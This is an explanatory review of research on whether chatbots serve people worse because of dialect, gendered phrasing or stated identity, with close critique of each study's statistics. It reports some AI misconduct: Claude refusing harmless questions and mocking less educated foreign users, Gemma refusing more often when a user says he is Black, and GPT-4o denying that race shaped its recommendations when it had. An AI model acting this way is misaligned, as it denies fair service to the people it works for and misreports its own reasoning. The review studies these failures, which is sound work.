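Text converted into dialect by a program overstates the effect of dialect when it contains more dialect features than a person would use. By default, the conversion program Multi-VALUE inserts a fairly common feature 60 per cent of the time. If a request has room for five such features and each is inserted independently, all five appear in about 8 per cent of cases (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Chen and colleagues set the program to its maximum, which they describe as a deliberate worst case. Harvey and colleagues used the default and still had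 to discard some Appalachian questions because the program had changed them so much that their meaning was no longer clear.

Multi-VALUE understates the effect because it changes grammar and a little spelling, but not vocabulary or the way people phrase a request. The AAE speakers who wrote for ReDial changed all four. One of them wrote "wrap it up" where the standard instruction was to "encode" the answer, a change no grammatical rule would produce.

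Lin and colleagues compared the human AAE rewrites with versions made by applying Multi-VALUE's AAE rules to the standard problems at increasing strength. The models' scores generally fell as the number of AAE features rose, but even at the highest setting they fell less than with the human rewrites. The words and phrases that best distinguished the human AAE text from the standard text predicted GPT-4o's failures slightly better than the features in the rules did (a rank correlation of −0.32 against −0.26).

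For AAE, generated text probably understates the problem, which fits the earlier studies in which artificial AAE had smaller effects than real AAE. The human rewrites are not quite natural either. People paid to rewrite a maths problem in AAE may use more of it than they would when typing their own question to a chatbot. None of these studies compared generated with human-written text for Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, so the drops reported for email assistants could be too large or too small.

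### How large the gap is in practice

On questions with a definite answer, the best recent models in these tests fail about three more times in a hundred when the question is in dialect. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points on the AAE problems, and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell by an average of 3.0 points on questions about old emails. For GPT-5.5, this small drop in accuracy meant about a third more mistakes, because it got 12.0 per cent of the AAE problems wrong, compared with 8.9 per cent of the standard ones.

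Someone who asks ten such questions a week would get roughly 16 extra wrong answers in a year (10 × 52 × 0.031). Most would probably do little harm, and the user could ask again, but a wrong deadline for a deposit claim could cost her the deposit. The estimate depends on everyday questions resembling exam problems, which nobody has shown. The gap could be smaller for a plain question about a deposit, which is much easier to follow than a logic puzzle with six premises. It could be larger for a message that depends on a form like "I been paid him".

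The gap can be much larger in narrower products, as it was when Rufus treated a question without "is" as a search. It can also grow in tasks with many steps, where one misunderstanding can spoil the whole task. If each of ten steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time in standard English and 98 per cent in dialect, the whole task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time in standard English and 82 per cent in dialect (0.99¹⁰ and 0.98¹⁰).

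Many AAE speakers also write standard English and can avoid the gap by switching to it. Lin and colleagues cite research suggesting that uneven performance pushes AAE speakers to switch when they use language technology, although many people would rather use their own dialect. If the second tenant rewrites her question in standard English, she should get the same answer as the first tenant, but she has to do extra work.

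## Phrasing associated with women and men

Two people who write standard English can ask for the same thing in different ways. One types, "Write an email asking my landlord for my deposit." The other types, "Maybe we could write my landlord a lovely email about the deposit, don't you think?" The second person softens the request with a hedge ("maybe") and uses a tag question ("don't you think?"), the collective "we" and an expressive adjective ("lovely"). In 1973 the linguist Robin Lakoff argued that women use more hedges, tag questions and expressive adjectives than men because women have less power in society. Her argument was largely speculative, and she asked other researchers to test it.

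### How much more women use these forms

In *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, Leaper and Robnett (2011) combined 29 studies of face-to-face conversation, with 3,502 participants in all. They measured the gap with Cohen's d:

d = (women's average − men's average) / standard deviation

Women used more tentative language than men overall (d = 0.23), including more tag questions (0.23) and hedges (0.15). If hedging follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen woman hedges more than a randomly chosen man about 54 times in 100. For tentative language as a whole, the gap was 0.28 in laboratories but only 0.09 elsewhere, and the smaller gap could be due to chance.

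According to UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, Nicholas Palomares studied nearly 300 students and found that women were more tentative in some situations and men in others. The difference depended on the topic and on whether they were writing to someone of their own gender.

In *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016) sorted the words of 52,401 Facebook users into 1,281 topics and compared how much women and men used each topic. The average absolute gap was small (0.12). The expressive adjective "wonderful" appeared in several of the topics that women used most, but next to words like "birthday", "sister" and "family". Women may therefore have used the word more because they wrote more about birthdays, which would not be a reason to use it when requesting a cover letter.

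Very little of this evidence comes from messages to chatbots. For *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected the coding conversations of 15 men and 13 women. The women more often used personal pronouns, hedged with modal verbs and wrote "can you". The researchers then trained a classifier to guess a user's gender from a single prompt. It was right about 62 per cent of the time on new prompts, compared with 58 per cent for always guessing "man".

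Women probably use these forms a little more on average, but the way a chatbot responds to hedging affects anyone who hedges a lot, including many men.

### 427 requests in two versions

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether such phrasing changes the help people get with writing at work. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Of these, 200 asked for an email, 200 for a job application or cover letter, and 27 for a resignation letter. GPT-4 then rewrote each request twice. The women-associated version added hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and "we", and the men-associated version removed them and made the request more direct. For example, the men-associated version of one request reads "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and the women-associated version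 reads "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team".

The evidence cited for associating these features with women is uneven. The claim that women use tag questions about twice as often as men is based on two studies of film dialogue, which can only show how screenwriters think women talk.

Three annotators compared 60 of the rewrites with the original requests and judged, by majority vote, that 57 still asked for at least roughly the same thing. Three annotators also rated how realistic some of the requests were, from 1 to 5. Real requests averaged 4.37, the men-associated versions 4.33, and the women-associated versions 3.35. A model might therefore respond to how unnatural the women-associated versions sound.

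The women-associated email requests also contained unusually many hedges, averaging nine each, compared with about three in the men-associated ones. Only about 5 per cent of full-sentence prompts in WildChat contain a hedge.

Some rewrites also changed the task. One user had asked for a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. The men-associated version contains only that request, while the women-associated version adds that the letter should be more engaging and bring out her passion for the water. A livelier letter in response to the women-associated version would therefore be what the user requested.

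### Plainer, slightly less formal answers

GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model answered the requests. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

Requests with phrasing associated with women generally got answers with shorter words, easier sentences and a lower school grade level. The pattern was clearest for emails and job applications. Resignation letters showed few significant differences, but 27 requests are too few to detect a small effect.

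Van Koevering and Field then repeated the experiment with an added instruction to sign off with a particular name, using the ten most common women's names and the ten most common men's names from the 1990 US census. This lets a reader compare the effect of phrasing with the effect of a name. The table gives differences between average answers, women-associated minus men-associated. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5 per cent level.

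| Measure | Effect of phrasing | Effect of name |
|---|---|---|
| Emails: number of words | −11 | −8 |
| Emails: reading ease (0 to 100) | +1.7* | −1.0 |
| Emails: school grade level | −0.3* | 0.0 |
| Job applications: number of words | 0 | −2 |
| Job applications: reading ease (0 to 100) | +3.6* | +0.2 |
| Job applications: school grade level | −0.4* | +0.1 |

None of the name effects was significant, which agrees with OpenAI's much larger study of user names. Van Koevering and Field describe the effects of phrasing as large. In job applications, they are large compared with the effects of names but small for a reader. Applications produced from phrasing associated with women required 13.3 years of schooling to read, compared with 13.7 for phrasing associated with men, and their words averaged 5.3 letters rather than 5.4.

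The paper's summary also describes the answers as shorter, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4's emails were significantly shorter in the first run. In the repeat, the difference was about 11 words in 200 and could be due to chance. The job applications were equally long.

Formality showed the same kind of small difference. The researchers measured it for GPT-4 with a formula by Heylighen and Dewaele that compares two groups of words:

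F = (N − V + 100) / 2

Here N is the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and V is the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections. Emails scored 60.2 after women-associated requests and 63.1 after men-associated ones, and job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7. Both differences were significant. Resignation letters scored 59.7 and 61.0, and the paper gives two p-values for that difference, one significant and one not.

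Replacing one word in a hundred from the first group with one from the second lowers F by one point. The gap for emails is therefore about three words in a hundred, or six in a 200-word email. Some of those words may be outside the email, because the measures apparently covered the whole answer. In the mid-year review example, the answer to the women-associated request opens with the chatbot saying it is happy to help and suggesting a basic structure, while the answer to the men-associated request starts with the email. By a rough count, this opening would score about 47, and adding it to a 200-word email that scores 63 would lower the total to about 61. Measuring only the text that the user would send would show how much of the gap remains.

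Two other measures, the density of polite expressions and "clout" (which compares confident words with tentative ones), showed no significant difference for any type of document. The women-associated requests contained at least seven times as many polite expressions as the men-associated ones, but the resulting emails and letters were about equally polite.

### Copying the user's style

A chatbot that matched its users' style would also give plainer answers to people who write less formally, whatever their gender. Van Koevering and Field call this mirroring, and they tested GPT-4's answers for it in two ways.

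They first tried to predict each property of an answer from the same property of the request, such as the answer's readability from the request's. They measured how well this worked with R², the share of the variation in the answers that the prediction accounts for.

| Property | Emails | Job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 6.5% | 18.8% |
| Number of different words | 9.9% | 34.1% |
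| Reading ease | 8.0% | 25.4% |
| Grade level | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Formality | 8.1% | 2.9% |

(The text of the paper gives 3.7 per cent for formality in emails, but its appendix gives 8.1.)

Longer requests got shorter answers, which is the opposite of mirroring. The other shares of variation explained are low, and Van Koevering and Field conclude that simple mirroring can't explain the results. This conclusion is too strong, because most of the variation in formality comes from other things, such as what each letter is about, and any single cause, including the phrasing, will explain only a little of it. For job applications, the difference in formality between the two phrasings had a p-value of 0.002, which with 400 answers corresponds to about 2.4 per cent of the variation. The formality of the request explained 2.9 per cent, so mirroring could be big enough to produce the whole difference.

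Their second test, which is more convincing but narrower, checked whether the answers were plainer because GPT-4 had copied hedges, tag questions, adjectives and "we" from the requests. GPT-4 did copy some of these. After women-associated requests, its emails contained 1.5 hedges on average, compared with 1.0 after men-associated ones, and its job applications used "we" and similar words about twice as often. But these features accounted for only part of the difference on a few measures. For instance, they explained 0.6 per cent of the variation in the readability of emails. Copying particular words is therefore not the main cause, though GPT-4 may still have matched the general tone of the requests.

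Further prompts could separate hedging from informality. They could compare "I wonder whether we might perhaps draft a letter of application", which is hedged but formal, with "gimme a cover letter", which is direct but casual. If the hedged, formal request still got the plainer letter, the reason could not be that the model was matching the user's formality.

Van Koevering and Field also suggest that models may treat phrasing as a sign of gender. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small Llama model. The classifiers could tell phrasing associated with women from phrasing associated with men 98.8 per cent of the time, and women's sign-off names from men's 71.7 per cent of the time. Both worked best at the fifth of the model's 28 layers. These results are weak evidence that the model links phrasing to gender. The phrasings differ in so many words that they are easy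 to tell apart, and the researchers conclude that the model represents phrasing and names largely independently within that layer. Training a classifier on names and then testing it on phrasing would be more direct.

The effect could still do harm even if the model were only mirroring the user's tone. Someone who asks casually for a cover letter usually wants it to suit the employer, not to match the tone of the request. Whether mirroring is the cause matters because it changes what developers would need to fix.

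### Whether a plainer letter is a worse one

None of these measures shows that the women-associated requests got worse answers. Many writing guides recommend short words and easy sentences, and an email that takes one less minute to read may get a quicker reply. Both versions of the job applications were hard to read, so making them slightly easier could have helped the applicant. Employers also differ in how formal they want a letter to be.

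Van Koevering and Field made a small attempt to measure quality by showing GPT-4 pairs of its own letters, one written for each phrasing, and asking which author seemed more competent, senior, smart and powerful. They have results for 78 pairs of job applications and 27 pairs of resignation letters.

| Which author seems more… | Women-associated | Men-associated | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| competent | 11 | 25 | 67 |
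| smart | 13 | 28 | 64 |
| senior | 34 | 45 | 26 |
| powerful | 34 | 39 | 32 |

(Two of the answers about competence were unusable.)

When GPT-4 picked a winner on competence or smartness, it chose the men-associated letter about twice as often as the women-associated one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But it rated most of these pairs as ties. A single language model is also a poor substitute for an employer, especially since other models of its generation preferred formal, standard writing in tests of dialect. The researchers treat this test as preliminary.

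Ratings by the people who receive such letters would be more informative. Recruiters could read both letters for the same job, without knowing how the user had phrased the request, and choose which applicant to interview. If they preferred the men-associated letter 55 times in 100, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference. Managers could compare emails in the same way. Users' opinions also matter, because a person who asks for something warm may be happy with a less formal letter. Researchers could ask users what they think of the letter, or count how many changes they make before sending it.

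Until someone does this, the experiment shows only that phrasing slightly changed the style of some older models' answers, not that it caused a quality-of-service harm.

### Coding help and code review

Code is easier to judge than a letter, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In the second of three studies, Janzen and colleagues asked people with programming experience to complete two tasks with a chatbot of their choice. The first task was to write a program that checks passwords. The instructions were in an audio recording so that nobody could paste them into the chat. The second task was to fix a faulty program that counts valid hashtags.

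Women submitted 39 solutions and men 58. The women's programs passed the tests 38.5 per cent of the time and the men's 43.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could have reliably detected only a very large gap, since its margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way. It also compared people rather than phrasings, so differences in experience could hide an effect of phrasing or be mistaken for one.

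For their third study, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves and gave several models five standard programming tasks. Pass rates did not differ significantly between prompt styles, ranging from 54 to 57 per cent. The feminine prompts produced longer code that scored higher on a measure of how easy it is to maintain, but their wording called for such code. The feminine prompt included a request for brief comments and words like "maintainable" and "well-documented", while the masculine one included words like "streamlined" and a request for code only. A model that followed these instructions would produce the same difference without responding to gendered style.

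The second study also tested language models as code reviewers, a role companies give them before code goes into a product. Eleven models reviewed the 97 solutions and either approved each one or asked for changes. They approved the women's code in 70.6 per cent of reviews and the men's in 62.9 per cent. Llama models showed the biggest gap (52.6 and 36.2 per cent), and Anthropic's models the smallest (84.6 and 81.9 per cent).

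Janzen and colleagues report the overall gap of 7.7 points as significant, but their test treats the 1,067 reviews as independent, even though eleven models reviewed each solution. The margin of error would be about 6 points if the reviews were independent and about 19 if the models always agreed. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, so the gap may well be due to chance.

The models reviewed each program without being told the author's gender or shown the conversation that produced it. The women's programs were slightly simpler on average, though not significantly so, and a reviewer could reasonably prefer simpler code without knowing who wrote it. The study doesn't show that the models favoured women, or that they reacted to how anyone had phrased a request.

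### Hedged answers in job interviews

Hedging has a clearer effect when a model judges the person who hedges. For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions for software engineers. In each simulated interview, a model scored the answers to ten randomly chosen questions on a scale of 1 to 5, then decided whether the candidate should advance. The team ran 20 interviews in each style on each of seven models, most of them small.

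Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident answers 3.28, so hedging lowered the rating by 0.67 points, or 20 per cent. (The paper's summary gives 25.6 per cent because it divides by the lower score.) Every model rated the confident answers higher, by between 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model and 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers read 11 of Llama's decisions for each style and found praise for the candidate's clarity in eight of the decisions on confident answers and none of those on hedged answers.

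Kharchenko and colleagues checked by hand that the two answers to each question contained the same information, but in some of their published examples the content differs. When asked how they balance several projects, only the confident candidate mentions task management tools. When asked for their greatest strength, the confident candidate explains how they solve problems, while the hedging candidate says they enjoy it. A human interviewer might also prefer the confident answers for their content. In another pair, the hedge makes the answer more accurate. The hedging candidate says that Big-O notation, a way of describing how a program slows down as its input grows, is "mainly" about the worst case. The confident candidate leaves out "mainly", although programmers also use the notation for average cases.

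The penalty for frequent hedging is also much larger than the penalty from the average difference in hedging between women and men. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. Their sample answers contain roughly one hedge in every 17 words, or about 60 per 1,000. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of hedges, the 1.8 extra hedges would lower the average woman's score by about 0.02 points on the five-point scale (0.67 × 1.8 / 60). A woman or man who hedges in every sentence could lose most of a point, which may be enough to lose the job.

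## Stated identity and identity inferred from writing

Suppose the second tenant is Black. She can tell the chatbot so, which is an explicit cue, or the chatbot can guess it from her AAE, which is an implicit one. If she gets worse help, the cause could be either cue, and a test that changes only one of them may miss it. A chatbot could behave in at least three ways:

| What the chatbot reacts to | Test that changes the stated identity | Test that changes the dialect |
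|---|---|---|
| Statements about the user | gap | no gap |
| Words and grammar themselves | no gap | gap |
| The user's group, stated or guessed | gap | gap |

An auditor who changes only the stated identity would miss a chatbot's reaction to grammar. Changing only the dialect would reveal that reaction, but not whether the chatbot had inferred the tenant's race or simply responded to "be keeping". A real chatbot may do both to some degree, and may also react to stated identity.

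### Biographies before exam questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested explicit cues in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by putting a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are all out of date now.

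The main biographies described a neuroscientist from Boston, an Indian astrophysicist with imperfect English, a Texan with little schooling, and a Russian villager with little schooling and limited English. On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower for the less educated users and the non-native speakers than with no biography. There was less of an effect on the science questions, where Claude did significantly worse for the less educated users, but GPT-4's small drops could be due to chance.

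Claude also refused more questions from less educated foreign users, choosing none of the answers 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. The rate was 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans and 3.8 per cent for educated foreigners, so neither trait had this effect alone. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2 per cent of the time for every type of user. In one example, Claude declined to tell the Russian villager which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Without the biography, it answered that nuclear bombs do.

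When Poole-Dayan and her co-authors read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of Claude's responses to less educated users. For educated users and for the other models, the figure was under 1 per cent. If the 43.7 per cent is a share of refusals alone, about one in twenty of Claude's responses to less educated foreign users was a condescending refusal (0.109 × 0.437 ≈ 0.048). It isn't entirely clear that it is, because some of the published examples are answers. In one, Claude correctly identifies a bar graph, but in imitation Russian English.

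These biographies mix the two kinds of cue. The Texan says that he had little schooling, and he also writes "ain't" and drops the "g" from "fishing". The researchers therefore ran a smaller test with pairs of biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and identical hobbies. Claude's scores, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Biography | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
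| None | 78.2 | 95.6 |
| American, more educated | 76.5 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, more educated | 77.4 | 94.8 |
| American, less educated | 74.1 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2 | 69.3 |

This is good evidence that Claude reacted to the stated facts, especially the combination of low education and Iranian origin. The score of 69.3 per cent counts refusals as failures, so Claude didn't necessarily answer all the other questions wrongly.

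GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this test. It may have reacted more to the non-standard English in the main biographies than to the stated education. But another set of biographies of less educated people lowered its SciQ scores by 2 or 3 points, so the evidence is mixed. Llama 3's SciQ score fell by at least 11 points with every biography in the smaller test, and by 21 points with the educated American's. Any extra text probably lowered its accuracy, which is a fault but not discrimination.

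Nationality alone mattered little for educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for American, Iranian and Chinese users. Claude performed worse for Iranian users, but on TruthfulQA it performed better for Chinese users than when it was given no biography.

Few people introduce themselves before asking a question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies may be caricatures. The design is more realistic for chatbots with memory, which can store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) adapts the design to conversations about eating disorders and tests newer models. The other recent experiments on stated identity described below concern race and nationality, so they don't show whether current models still treat less educated users this way.

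### Names in ChatGPT's memory

A name is a partly explicit and partly implicit sign of identity, because the user states the name but the chatbot has to infer the user's group from it. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* explains that users often share their names, for example when they want help with an email. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats.

Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real chats from late 2023 and early 2024 and generated new answers as if the users had different names. The 1.1 million distinct messages covered 66 common tasks. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name each was for. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

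Some pairs fit a stereotype by accident, so the team subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

If 8 pairs in 10,000 fit a stereotype and 1 reverses it, the net rate is 0.07 per cent. In GPT-4o mini's answers, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as ordinary ones, so most of the stereotypes were not due to chance.

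In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent for every model. Stories had the highest rates, because the model is free to choose the characters and plot. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2 per cent on stories, while the others stayed below 1 per cent on every task. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed closely with people's ratings (correlation 0.86). Agreement was weaker for stereotypes about Black users (0.67) and Hispanic users (0.34), so the results on race are less reliable.

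The team also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that includes preference training. Harmful gender stereotypes triggered by names were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer afterwards. However, Hofmann's team had found almost no improvement in stereotypes about AAE between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so training that reduces reactions to names may leave reactions to dialect in place.

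There was a smaller difference in how simple the language was. GPT-4o judged the answer for the woman's name to be simpler in 52.1 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Van Koevering and Field likewise found slightly plainer answers to phrasing associated with women. But human raters agreed only moderately with GPT-4o about which answers were simpler (0.48), and few users would notice a difference this small.

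### Real conversations before the same question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied implicit cues in real chats. They used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, which records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before each of about 530 questions on medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries. Everyone's conversation was followed by the same questions, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

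The models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answered with "yes", "no" or a salary in dollars. The correct answer never depended on who was asking. The medical questions, for instance, were about whether to see a doctor for a symptom, and a doctor had confirmed that the advice should be the same for every group.

Kearney and colleagues report two measures. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model answers two groups significantly differently, in either direction. Bias is a consistent difference in one direction across all the questions on a subject. Suppose a model is 4 percentage points more likely to send Black users than white users to the doctor for headaches and coughs, and 4 percentage points less likely for fevers and rashes. If all four differences are significant, its sensitivity is 100 per cent, but its bias is zero because the differences cancel.

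Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on nearly half of the medical questions, and for some subjects and groups the share exceeded 50 per cent. Chance alone would produce differences on about 5 per cent. For medicine and law, however, the team chose the questions on which each model was most uncertain. Uncertain answers change more easily, so such differences would probably be less common on ordinary questions.

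The direction of the bias varied by subject. The table compares each group with white users, men or young adults.

| Subject | Main differences |
|---|---|
| Medicine | Both models more often advised most non-white groups to seek care, but advised users of mixed ethnicity and older users to do so less often. Qwen3 also advised non-binary users to seek care less often. |
| Law | Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers and users of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones. Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers. |
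| Benefits | Both models less often told women and non-binary users that they were eligible. |
| Politics | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary users and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users and older users. |
| Salary | Both models suggested less to non-white users, and older users also got lower figures. Llama 3 suggested more to women, and Qwen3 suggested more to non-binary users. |

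The pattern doesn't simply favour white men. More advice to see a doctor isn't always better either, since it can mean an unnecessary trip.

The differences were also small. The largest salary gap was just over $400 a year, or 0.4 per cent of a $100,000 salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the scales on the gender and ethnicity charts extend to about 0.1 in log-odds, which would raise an even chance of "yes" to 52.5 per cent. With about 800,000 answers on each subject, even differences this small can be statistically significant.

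### Topic, opinion or style

The paper's title attributes these differences to the way people talk, but the earlier conversations also differ in what people talk about. In two of PRISM's three types of conversation, participants had to discuss their values or something controversial. If an older participant argues against climate policy and the next question is about climate change, the model may be adapting to that opinion rather than to the writing style. Kearney's team adjusted for the type of conversation, but not for its topic or the opinions in it. They also note that some users may have stated their identity outright.

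Another problem is that the comparison by ethnicity didn't adjust for region, even though most of the Black participants came from Africa. A gap between Black and white users may therefore partly be a gap between Africans and Europeans or Americans. This could explain why both models gave Black users more conservative answers, which a stereotype of Black American voters wouldn't predict.

The experiment therefore shows that something in real conversations shifts the answers, but not how much of the shift comes from language. It could also understate the effect of language, since everyone's final question had the same wording. The second tenant would normally ask about her deposit in her own dialect.

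Two later studies control better for conversation topic. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reused Kearney's medical, legal and salary questions, but placed conversations by Black and white Americans before them. Some conversations came from PRISM, and others came from a second collection in which different people had begun with the same message. Average outcomes for the two groups were nearly equal with both collections. This is compatible with Kearney's results, in which the salary gap was only 0.4 per cent. The paper also cites Neplenbroek and colleagues, who found that the topic of an earlier conversation was an important predictor of the advice that followed.

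*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes artificial conversations based on 50 scenarios. Conversations within each scenario differ only in hints such as foods, hobbies and cultural references. This keeps the topic roughly constant, but the hints are still content, not grammar. To isolate language, researchers could rewrite only the user's messages in AAE, keeping the topic and opinions the same.

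### Universities and places to live

Kearney and colleagues also cite a null result from *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024). In that study, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues generated about 120,000 requests for advice on which university to attend or which neighbourhood to live in. Some users stated their race, some mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation they volunteered for, and some used grammatical features of a dialect. The researchers used official statistics to calculate the average share of the user's race in the places that seven models recommended.

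Stated race strongly affected the recommendations for everyone except white users, the associated references had a weaker effect, and dialect had almost none. The main text describes the effect of dialect as occasionally significant but minimal, while the limitations section reports no significant differences from dialect alone.

Dialect did seem to affect the reasons the models gave. Even when the requests differed only in dialect, the explanations for Black users emphasized part-time job opportunities and access to buses and the subway more. The null result therefore applies only to which places the models recommended, not to how they described them. Kantharuban and colleagues mostly varied grammar, and they note that other features of a dialect might have had more effect.

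A different recommendation isn't necessarily worse. A student who asks the model to keep in mind that she is Black may want to hear about historically Black universities, but a student who writes in AAE hasn't asked the model to consider her race.

The models did not reliably disclose the influence of race, so asking a chatbot whether it took race into account is not a reliable test. GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5 per cent Black when it received no cue about race. When Black users asked whether their race had influenced the answer, the average was 15.9 per cent where GPT-4o said no and 35.6 per cent where it said yes.

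### Stated race and dialect in one experiment

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two kinds of cue directly. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In three conditions, a short biography described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Two other conditions had no biography and an instruction written in AAE or Singaporean English. The control had no biography and an instruction in standard English.

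Qwen never refused. The table shows how often Gemma did.

| Group | Stated in a biography | No biography |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% (AAE) |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% (standard English control) |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% (Singaporean English) |

Users whose biography said they were Black were refused 8.2 points more often than those whose biography said they were white. The biographies differed in only one word, so this is a clear effect of stated race. But the white biography raised refusals by 16.2 points over the control, so most of the Black biography's increase over the control came from having a biography at all.

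Gemma refused users who wrote in AAE far less often than users who said they were Black, but slightly more often than users in the control condition. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safety measures, although only Singaporean English lowered refusals below the control.

"Refusal" is also a broad term here, since only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. In the other 98 per cent, Gemma asked the user to clarify or to supply the rest of the text. That is still poor service, because these users have to ask again when others don't. The experiment didn't include any dangerous requests, so the result isn't evidence that dialect gets models to give out dangerous information.

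The dialect conditions also produced less softened content. A classifier scored how negatively each answer portrayed the people in it, from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Answers to users who said they were Black scored 0.005 lower than answers to users who said they were white. Compared with the control, answers to the AAE instruction scored 0.006 higher and those to the Singaporean English instruction scored 0.016 higher. These gaps are tiny for an individual reader. Whether a more negative answer is worse also depends on the facts, since a sentence about a politician's conviction shouldn't be flattering.

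The paper also reports larger differences between "explicit" and "implicit" prompts, but the implicit group includes the standard English control. Those differences therefore combine the effect of dialect with the effect of leaving out the biography.

The dialect appeared only in one short instruction, while the Wikipedia text stayed in standard English. The researchers drafted the instructions with the help of a language model and checked them against linguistic guidelines, but no native speaker wrote them. Because each dialect had only one instruction, a single odd word could affect every answer in that condition. The responses of two small models to two particular instructions are weak evidence of how chatbots treat people who speak these dialects.

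### Four cues for the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, which reused Kearney's questions, offers the broadest comparison. It tested stated identity, first names, AAE and earlier conversations on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and the much stronger GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of subject and model, at least two cues for race led to significant gaps in opposite directions. In about a third of cases, an auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of racial bias.

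African American English (AAE) agreed least with the other cues. Names usually made little difference, even for GPT-5.2, which is consistent with OpenAI's older results.

The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to indicate a Black user. For names, it gives the range across three lists.

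| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| AAE | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo never guessed "Black" from AAE, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Outcomes for AAE prompts were 4 to 8 per cent higher or lower than those for standard English. OLMo therefore seems to react to the words and grammar themselves. However, a model's guess is only indirect evidence of what it has inferred, because it may avoid naming a race even when its answer reflects one.

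GPT-5.2's salary suggestions may depend on its guess about the user's race. It suggested salaries about $1,200 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed white. The race that the cue was meant to signal had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for the guess. This is a correlation, so some other feature of the prompts could have influenced both the guess and the salary.

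### Why the results differ

Two results that seem to conflict may have the same cause. In matched guise probing, the newer models associated Black people with favourable adjectives, while Gemma refused more often when a user said he was Black. Preference training could produce both results if it taught models to respond cautiously whenever someone mentions race. Such a model might choose favourable adjectives for the group but refuse more often when asked to write about politics. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving a single model both tasks.

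The results on dialect differ partly because the tasks differed. AAE lowered scores on reasoning problems but barely changed university recommendations. The reasoning problems were written entirely in AAE, so misreading a phrase could lead to a wrong answer. Kantharuban's team changed only a few grammatical features, and a model can misread part of a request for university recommendations and still produce a reasonable list. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, the text to complete was in standard English, so the dialect was unlikely to cause a misunderstanding.

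The apparent effect of AAE in their experiment also depends on the baseline. AAE looks beneficial compared with a stated Black identity, but slightly harmful compared with plain standard English. The comparison with plain standard English is the relevant one for the second tenant, because neither tenant included a biography.

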